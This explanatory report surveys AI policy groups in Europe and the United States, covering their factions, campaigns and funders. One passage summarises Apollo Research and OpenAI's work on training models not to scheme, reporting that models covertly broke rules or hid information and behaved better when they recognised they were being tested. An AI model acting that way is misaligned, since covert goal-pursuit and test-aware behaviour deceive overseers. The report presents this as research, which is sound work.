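This kind of work depends on access to data. When AlgorithmWatch studied tools that make fake nude images of real people, X refused its request for data with what seemed to be a standard reply, while Apple's and Google's app stores made access fairly easy (AlgorithmWatch, *Sexualized images on X*). In April 2026, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported a ban on such images but asked legislators to word it so that it would not prohibit legitimate uses. The amended Act contains a ban. AlgorithmWatch still opposed the amendments as a whole because they also delayed safeguards and weakened transparency.

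### Consumer groups, unions and lobbying watchdogs

The European Consumer Organisation, known by its French initials BEUC, was founded in 1962 and represents more than 40 national consumer associations. It treats chatbots much like any other product that might mislead or injure buyers. Its members can test products and help customers bring claims, which few digital-rights groups have the staff to do at scale. BEUC and EDRi often work together, and in 2025 they held a round table on how national authorities should handle complaints under the EU's data-protection law.

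The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), founded in 1973, represents about 45 million workers through its national unions. It wants a separate EU directive on software that assigns, monitors or assesses work, because the AI Act regulates AI largely as a product and gives workers few new rights to bargain over it. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on such software. Unions can also act without a new law, since many already negotiate with employers over monitoring and working time.

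Both bodies care about technical standards. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as adequate human oversight, and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Few people outside industry have the time and money to attend years of meetings of the committees that write the standards. European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* lists a grant of €118,800 to ANEC, a consumer group that specialises in standards, partly so that AI technologists can comment on the drafts.

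Corporate Europe Observatory, which started in 1997, publishes research on business lobbying in Brussels, often using official documents that it obtains through freedom-of-information requests. In January 2025, it reported that more than half of the members of the main AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. LobbyControl has done similar work in Germany since 2005, and the two groups regularly add up what technology companies declare in the EU Transparency Register. Neither group has to settle how an AI system should work to do this research. Other groups can use their findings to help legislators and journalists see whose interests lie behind a technical argument.

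### Research institutes

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford about ten years ago and moved its main office to London in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending at $11.9 million, almost double the previous year's, and its full-time staff at 40. It advises governments and AI companies, including on the safety frameworks in which the companies promise to limit risk. One of its directors was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

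In a 2025 GovAI study, Luca Righetti tried to estimate risk from test results. Developers test whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, but an official cannot tell from a score how many people might die. Righetti built a simple risk model from historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

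Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind, so the total depends heavily on how far such an outbreak would spread. Six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records reached similar middle estimates, but all of them were very uncertain. The study is probably most useful for setting out the steps between a test score and a policy, so that critics can dispute each one.

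GovAI is also one of Europe's main training organisations. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700. It reports the number of fellows as both 74 and 81, but either figure means it accepted fewer than one applicant in 200. About 60% of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Some join the UK's AI Security Institute or think tanks, and others join Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so GovAI also trains staff for the companies it studies.

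The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, pays more attention to what the public wants. In a 2025 survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in the UK said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points from about two years earlier. The result shows ministers that the public supports regulation, but such a general question can't establish which rules people would accept if those rules made services slower or more expensive.

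Two centres in Cambridge study AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, studies threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and extreme climate change. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016, studies only AI, but across many disciplines. Two of its researchers warned in 2024 that companies could advertise to bereaved people through chatbots that imitate their dead relatives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the risks of advanced AI at the Leverhulme Centre, also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act.

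The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that works mostly with the British government and treats AI as an extreme risk alongside biological threats. In 2024 it urged ministers to create a system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on how aviation and medicine learn from accidents. Like the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, it looks for specific measures that officials could adopt without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.

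### Safety groups in policy and research

Several small groups advocate for AI safety in Brussels, Paris and Bern. The Future Society, which started at Harvard in 2014, now does much of its work on EU rules. CeSIA, a French centre founded in 2024, combines teaching and technical research with advocacy. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank that also works in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's EU team may be most useful to other groups for its fortnightly newsletter, which lists official drafts that are open for comment.

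In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and the groups wanted it to be ready to test models itself, fine companies or remove a model from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's strictest duties apply based on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for officials who could check claims about computing power and test results. Advocates in Illinois had a similar worry about that state's audits.

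SaferAI, a nonprofit in Paris, rates how well AI developers manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, but still classed its risk management as weak. Such ratings put pressure on companies that care about their reputation. However, the ratings rely mostly on published documents, so a company may raise its score by describing its procedures better.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, is Europe's best-known independent evaluator of frontier models. It looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported trying to train two models not to scheme. They taught the models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then tested them in situations that gave them a reason to break a rule or hide information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such covert actions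 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which made them behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Apollo, like METR, depends on developers' consent. It could study this only because OpenAI let it take part in the training.

### Campaigns

ControlAI and PauseAI have similar aims, but they campaign differently. ControlAI, in London, asks legislators for individual meetings, where it explains the risk and invites them to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had signed. Signing is easy and does not commit a politician to a particular bill, but it gives the campaign a list of people to approach when a bill is proposed.

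Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands, and volunteers have since started groups in other countries. The groups hold protests and write to politicians. In June 2025, PauseAI supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. The subject was as technical as that of the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, but the accusation of a broken promise was easy to explain to passersby.

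### How the work differs from the United States

In Washington or Springfield, a group's hardest task is usually getting a bill passed, but in Brussels much remains undecided after the vote because the Commission still has to issue guidelines, codes and forms. Uuk describes a typical example from November 2026. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems, such as public authorities, to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. The Commission has drafted the form they will have to fill in and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. A group that gets one good question added could influence thousands of assessments, but it will find it hard to interest newspapers or donors in that work.

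Such work favours people who know the procedure. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), 35 organisations and researchers complained that, without the official forum for outside advice, most discussion was with those who already had contacts in Brussels. The forum has since met twice.

Enforcement also happens in 27 capitals and in many languages. Americans for Responsible Innovation's state staff are thinly spread, but they can all work in English. A European group needs someone who knows the national law and can write to the authority in its language. In Greece, Homo Digitalis complained in 2020 about a €4 million police project for checking faces and fingerprints during street stops. The data-protection authority ruled the project unlawful in December 2025, before the police had fully introduced it. Five years is a long time for a small group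 to follow one case. Homo Digitalis now plans to build the country's first public register of AI systems that the authorities use.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. EDRi reports that a French court found a town's use of video-analysis software illegal after its member La Quadrature du Net sued. Czech legislators approved new police rules on biometric databases despite opposition from Iuridicum Remedium, but the group's long criticism contributed to the shutdown of facial recognition at Prague Airport. In Slovenia, Danes je nov dan won a promise of a national AI register. In Croatia, officials rejected Politiscope's requests to include civil society in the working groups on the AI Act, even though the ombudsperson, the data-protection authority and industry representatives agreed that it should be included.

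European groups spend very little on elections, partly because many countries limit campaign spending. Europe has no equivalent of the contest between American super PACs, so groups cannot use advertising to reward or threaten legislators. They rely more on expertise, coalitions and the courts. This probably makes them less exposed to a sudden influx of political money from either side, but politicians also risk less by ignoring them.

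Budgets are smaller too, with one large exception.

| Organisation | Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi, Brussels office | 2025 | €2.47 million | €2.39 million |
| ECNL | 2025 | €2.74 million | €2.51 million |
| AlgorithmWatch | 2024 | €2.05 million | €1.73 million |
| Access Now, Belgian association | 2024 | $1.45 million | $1.46 million |
| Access Now, worldwide | 2024 | $16.8 million | $15.8 million |
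| GovAI | 2025 | Not stated | $11.9 million |

"Small" describes Europe's digital-rights groups better than it describes European groups in general. EDRi's office, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch together take in less than GovAI spends, though GovAI is itself much smaller than the Foundation for American Innovation, which has revenue of about $20 million. Some European capacity is also turning towards the United States. GovAI held its first fellowship in Washington in 2025, is opening an office there and wants more of its research to serve US policymakers.

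### Where groups are missing

EDRi's list of members, affiliates and observers includes organisations based in 20 of the 27 EU countries. It has none in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Cyprus, Malta or Luxembourg. Several other countries have few organisations on the list. Hungary has only one, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, while Germany has ten.

Membership of one network is an imperfect measure. All seven of the missing countries have unions and consumer associations, and some have human-rights groups interested in AI. But few of these have staff who can examine an algorithm or follow the AI Act full time. None of the 14 organisations whose grants the European AI & Society Fund most recently renewed is based in central or eastern Europe either, although the fund's *Annual report 2025* counts grants to projects in 27 countries. The renewals went only to existing grantees, so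 they are better evidence of which groups have lasted than of which might apply.

AI safety groups are even more concentrated, with most of those above working in London, Paris or Brussels. Charles University in Prague has a research group, Alignment of Complex Systems, but it studies how AI systems and people interact and does little lobbying. If the Slovak or Lithuanian government wanted independent advice on frontier models, it would probably have to get it from abroad.

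The gaps matter more for enforcing the AI Act than they did for writing it. One office in Brussels could lobby the Parliament for everyone, but it cannot watch what the police buy in every member state. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, so a group in Berlin could in principle file a complaint in Slovakia, but it would first need someone there to notice the system, obtain the documents and read them.

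## What do the groups disagree about?

Groups working on AI disagree about which harms matter most, how far governments should restrict AI development, and whether to cooperate with the companies that build the models. American groups also disagree about how to use elections.

### A map of the factions

The November 2026 edition of Gage's guide sorts American AI politics into six factions. The Tech Right, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AI to bring abundance and wants a single federal law to override state laws. The AI Safety faction fears a catastrophe and wants binding rules for frontier developers now. AI Ethics is mostly concerned with bias and discrimination, while the AI Populists care more about who controls the technology than about what it can do. MAGA Populists belong to President Trump's base but distrust Big Tech. Pragmatists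 work on the wording of bills.

In an earlier edition, Gage also lists words that the factions use differently. The AI Safety faction uses "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. "Safety" can mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children. Two groups can therefore sign the same statement and expect different laws to follow.

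The guide leaves out Europe and puts everyone who fears catastrophe in one faction. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits them up. It used AI to summarise and group about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts. One of the five resulting clusters, the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment", thinks good institutions and technical safeguards can make advanced AI safe. Another, the "High P(doom)ers", is named after "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. None of the five matches Gage's populists, probably because the post started from prominent accounts in the AI debate rather than unions or voters.

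### Present harms and future catastrophe

Critics of AI safety groups argue that money, staff and legislators' attention are limited, so whatever is spent on preventing a hypothetical disaster can't be used to help people whom AI is harming now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and find versions of it in the work of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad adds that talk of extinction helps companies look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to fix present problems. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines drone regulators who neglect collisions with passenger jets because they are preparing for superintelligent dogs that fly drones.

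Safety groups reply that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar argument in *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Safety groups can also argue that concern about one danger does not reduce concern about another, and some evidence supports this.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact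 of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

This is good evidence about people who read headlines. But critics such as Thorstad worry mainly about companies and politicians, and a legislature's time is limited in a way that a reader's sympathy is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

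Safety and ethics researchers do seem to work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by their safety and ethics keywords and mapped who wrote with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This probably overstates the separation, because the figure appears to leave out every collaboration with an author who had worked on both. Without those collaborations, their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1%. Authors who had worked on both made up 51% of those with at least two papers. Another measure suggests a smaller gap. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

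Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the safety side that engineers struggle to turn calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model.

Some rules would serve both sides, such as whistleblower protections and outside audits, which could expose a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous model. But laws written to prevent catastrophes often cover only the biggest developers, so California's SB 53 does little for a tenant wrongly rejected by a small company's software. Groups concerned with present harms also disagree with each other. Gage writes that Encode and the children's group Fairplay want online platforms to check users' ages, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology object that this would require people to identify themselves online.

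### Testing, slowing down or stopping

Encode, Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly ask legislators for disclosure, testing and audits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to control it.

The case for stopping starts from the fact that developers train a model instead of writing it line by line, so they cannot simply read its goals in the code. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports that campaigners such as Nate Soares, the institute's president, think modern machine learning has made alignment harder. A test can catch bad behaviour in today's model, but it can't show how a much more capable one will behave. Nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, the way engineers learn from a collapsed bridge.

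Advocates of testing can point out that legislatures are already passing the laws they support. A ban on superintelligence would have to define it, bind China and catch anyone who kept developing it in secret. The ban would also need tests to identify systems that are too capable, so evaluators' work would still be useful. Supporters of a halt worry that a company will treat a good test result as permission to continue.

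The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would be lifted once scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Others want to slow AI development. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) hopes that the United States and China will agree to "pace" the frontier. He thinks the US government could enforce a slowdown at home because only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in large buildings at known locations. He argues that most people already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a top political issue. If China refused, he would have the United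 States try persuasion, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage, although sabotage could easily start the kind of conflict a treaty is meant to prevent.

Much of this dispute depends on whether people could switch off a system that misbehaved. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement with the statement that people can always just turn off badly behaved AI. Those who thought humanity should never build artificial general intelligence averaged 1.8, while those who wanted to build it soon averaged 3.4. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people can share that concern without supporting a halt. The survey is small, only about a tenth of those invited answered, and AI has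 progressed rapidly in the nearly two years since.

### With the companies or against them

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research cooperate with developers because they need access. A company can also help pass a law, as Anthropic did in Illinois.

Groups that prefer confrontation think this cooperation makes critics too comfortable. Greenwood complains that safety researchers and company employees live in the same group houses and go to the same parties. This is weak evidence against any particular finding, but a fair reason to ask who else has checked it. AI Populists would rather use subpoenas and antitrust cases, which require a willing government but not a company's consent. Until there is such a government, outside critics often have only published documents to work from, as the Midas Project did.

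Even the AI Safety faction disagrees about Anthropic. According to Gage, some members see the company as a hypocrite for building the technology it warns about, while others see it as their best hope. This disagreement also affects how people classify its political donations. Gage counts Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI rules, as AI Safety money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers, executives and investors who have given over $180 million to industry-affiliated election groups. Both classifications are reasonable, because Anthropic wants stricter rules than Andreessen does but will also be subject to the rules it helps to write.

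### Both parties, or toxic money

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead Public First Action. Its network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The group seeks support from both parties because a federal law usually needs votes from both, and because both already include opponents of the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

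Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split among Republicans between technology libertarians such as Elon Musk and nationalist populists such as Bannon. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies argues that Trump's main adviser on AI represents Big Tech and is out of step with the president's voters. Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but a source told Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

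Two other super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to make accepting AI-industry money a liability for candidates. If voters punish one candidate for taking the industry's help, others may refuse it, which would make the industry's larger budget less useful. This could work without persuading any Republican leaders. Before the election, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group was targeting candidates of both parties in competitive districts.

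In practice the two super PACs mostly opposed Republicans. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that counts Senator Jon Husted twice because he is on both lists. There were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. All ten lost in a very good year for Democrats, so it is hard to tell how much the spending mattered. Public First's supporters can reasonably fear that AI rules will become a Democratic cause and stall whenever Republicans hold power.

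The groups also disagree about whose money is unacceptable. Guardrails Alliance takes donations from people who work in the AI industry, and according to Gage's earlier edition, the group's largest single donor was an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000. The group could distinguish employees' own money from their employers', but voters who see an attack advertisement may not. If Anthropic's money counts as industry money, every candidate whom Public First supports is a possible target of such advertisements.

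### Where they have acted together

Most of these groups oppose preemption if it leaves weak national rules or none. They find it harder to agree on what they want instead.

Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 drafted its 33 principles at a series of workshops. The principles include compulsory labels to distinguish bots from people, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Hardin lists Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, among the endorsers. A petition by the campaign group Ekō in support of the declaration combines concerns about surveillance, energy bills and human extinction.

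In polling on the 33 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the most popular was that humanity must remain in control of AI, which 83% of Americans agreed with. This principle is also one of the easiest to interpret in different ways. PauseAI can read it as a reason for a ban, while a rights group can read it as a reason to have a person review automated welfare decisions. The organisations displayed on the declaration's website include PauseAI, ControlAI and Public Citizen, but not the AI Now Institute, EPIC or the Center for Democracy and Technology.

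The Pro-Human AI Coalition is meant to be more permanent. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September. Its founders include Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations sit on the steering committee with the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic funder), Ergo Impact and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec). Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative, the Atlantic Council and the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

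The Pro-Human AI Coalition's terms are loose. Its five workstreams are coordinating policy, designing safe and open AI systems, working with countries other than the United States and China, developing campaign messages, and encouraging markets for better AI. None of them commits members to a particular bill, to a halt or to refusing company money, so a group can join without changing its position on any of the four disputes. The coalition's website contrasts the lobbyists of "Big AI" with humanity's coalition, yet Anthropic funds the election network of Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

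The coalition speaks for fewer digital-rights groups and unions than its broad language suggests. Access Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and AlgorithmWatch are not on the members' list. Neither is the American Federation of Teachers, although it endorsed the declaration and gives money to Guardrails Alliance. These groups may have declined to join, lacked the staff or not been invited.

### Choosing what to support

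Donating to the field as a whole still means taking sides, and donors may not know which sides they support if an intermediary chooses the recipients. A grant to PauseAI supports a ban, while a grant to an evaluator may help a developer show that its next model is safe enough to release. Governments that fund only the groups that work easily with developers will also strengthen one side of an unsettled argument. Dividing the money evenly doesn't avoid the problem, since it could fund both Encode's campaign for age checks and the Center for Democracy and Technology's campaign against them.

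## Who pays for the groups?

AI safety groups get most of their money from a handful of people who made their fortunes in technology. Digital-rights groups rely more on older foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur, and have less to spend. Only a few groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and epicenter.works, have thousands of paying supporters.

### AI safety funders

For years, AI safety received little money. Estimates put worldwide spending on it at about $9 million in 2017, and by mid-2023 the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had given the field about $307 million in total. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 alone.

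Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Coefficient also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its staff usually look for AI projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. In November 2025 it gave Redwood Research $36 million, about 9% of its AI safety grants for the year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

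Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of the money it reports comes from donors who follow its recommendations. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but has since become one of the biggest funders. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is interested in the misuse of AI and in how advanced AI systems might cooperate.

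The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so a group that wants to slow AI down may find him more sympathetic than a foundation attached to an AI developer.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Estimate |
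| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate, after $130M in announced grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of its planned range |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | Unknown | None |
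| Manifund | $6M | $6M | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | Its stated plan |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | Unknown | None |
| **Total** | **$554M** | **$1,780M** | |

Even the 2025 column is partly estimated. Coefficient's $400 million is the sum of the published grants from two of its funds. One of them covers global catastrophes in general, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI, but the sum also leaves out any unpublished grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's $10 million is a third of what it raised over three years.

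Coefficient could plausibly give the $1 billion expected for AI safety in 2026. It gave away about $1 billion in total in 2025, roughly 40% of it to AI safety. If it gives away $2 billion in 2026, half would have to go to AI safety to reach the expected amount.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient gave 72% of the listed money in 2025 and is expected to give 56% in 2026. Economists often measure a market's concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the results. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. With funders in place of sellers, AI safety funding scores about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,800 for 2026. A market with two equal sellers would score 5,000, and one with three equal sellers would score about 3,300.

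The fall in Coefficient's share depends on uncertain forecasts of giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If they had given nothing more after their first known grants of 2026, Coefficient's share would be about 67%. It would be 65% if only the OpenAI Foundation were excluded, which is the more relevant figure for a group that would refuse money linked to OpenAI.

The table counts some dollars twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The double counting has little effect because these intermediaries are so small. Removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot from the 2026 total would raise Coefficient's share by only one percentage point.

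Shared donors matter more than double counting. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, to which Moskovitz also contributed. A group with grants from Coefficient, Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could depend on Tallinn and Moskovitz for much of its income, even though it appears to have three supporters.

The list leaves out governments, companies that pay for research on their own models, and individuals who donate directly. It also omits the Future of Life Institute, which both campaigns and makes grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. METR has also raised money elsewhere, winning $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which the conference organisation TED runs to bring several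 donors together behind one large plan.

Companies have started to pay more too. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, besides the $40 million it gave Public First Action. Some of this money may go to think tanks and university centres, but it would not appear in any list of AI safety grants.

Few people decide where the philanthropic money goes. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If they split the $1.78 billion expected in 2026 evenly, each would allocate about $30 million to $60 million that year. The OpenAI Foundation has only about two people working on AI safety grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that the shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. The guide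 discloses that 80,000 Hours' primary funder is Coefficient, which is also the largest funder in the field. This illustrates how hard it is to find commentary on Coefficient from people it does not fund.

### Digital-rights funders

The best-known American supporters of digital-rights work are the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network. Ford and MacArthur each give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but technology is one of many subjects they fund. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, also set up Luminate, a London-based foundation that has supported digital-rights groups in Europe and elsewhere.

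In October 2025 ten foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI and promised it $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 and a tenth of what it will probably give in 2026. Digital-rights groups will receive only part of the money, because Humanity AI also covers education, culture and work. Some of it goes through a shared fund, and the foundations grant the rest themselves, including a few grants they might have made anyway.

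No published list of digital-rights funders is as complete as the one for AI safety, so the two fields' funding can't be compared exactly. Humanity AI doesn't include most grants from European foundations, and older programmes at Ford or MacArthur may continue alongside it. Even if digital-rights groups got twice Humanity AI's entire yearly average, they would still have little more than a third of the AI safety total for 2025.

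The difference is greater in Europe. Foundations such as Stiftung Mercator in Germany and Adessium in the Netherlands have supported work on technology and democracy. Several foundations also pool money in the European AI & Society Fund, which gave 14 groups a total of €1.8 million in its latest renewals. Coefficient's grant to Redwood was more than ten times that total and roughly four times the combined yearly income of EDRi's office, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch, though Redwood may spend it over several years.

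Digital-rights groups can also depend too much on one donor. Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, was a major funder of European human-rights groups for years. Its leaders then changed their priorities, and in 2023 it announced that it would end much of its work inside the EU. The groups had to look for other money just as the EU was finishing the AI Act.

The Center for Democracy and Technology accepts donations from technology companies, while Bits of Freedom refuses money from Big Tech and governments. A group that refuses company money has fewer funders to apply to, so the remaining foundations have more influence over whether it survives.

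### The critics' totals

Opponents of AI safety groups have also estimated the groups' funding. Fortune (2025) reported on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited this research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

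By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's total had reached $2.879 billion. This is a running total over many years and includes money from Bankman-Fried, which stopped in 2022. It is about five times what the listed funders gave in 2025, so reading it as one year's spending would greatly overestimate the groups' resources. Some of the increase since 2025 probably reflects the recent growth in grants, though counting more kinds of organisation could also have raised the total.

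The total also combines spending on research and campaigning. Redwood's $36 million pays largely for technical work on how to use an untrustworthy model safely, which AI companies want too. The total is therefore reasonable evidence of how much a few donors have invested in AI safety, but poor evidence of how much they have spent on changing public opinion.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a larger figure, claiming that a network of donors around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s article on these claims deceptive. AI grants alone probably don't add up to $5.9 billion. According to Smith, Coefficient had given about $7 billion to all causes since its launch, much of it for global health and animals. The Bull Moose Project puts donations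 to candidates, politically active nonprofits and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

### Money that depends on AI shares

The largest new sources of money are shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator's newsletter, Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is the main funder of SaferAI, the Paris group that rates Anthropic and its competitors.

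Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit they have not named so that they would not profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). This removes a personal financial motive, but if the nonprofit eventually spends the money on grants, their size will still depend on Anthropic's value.

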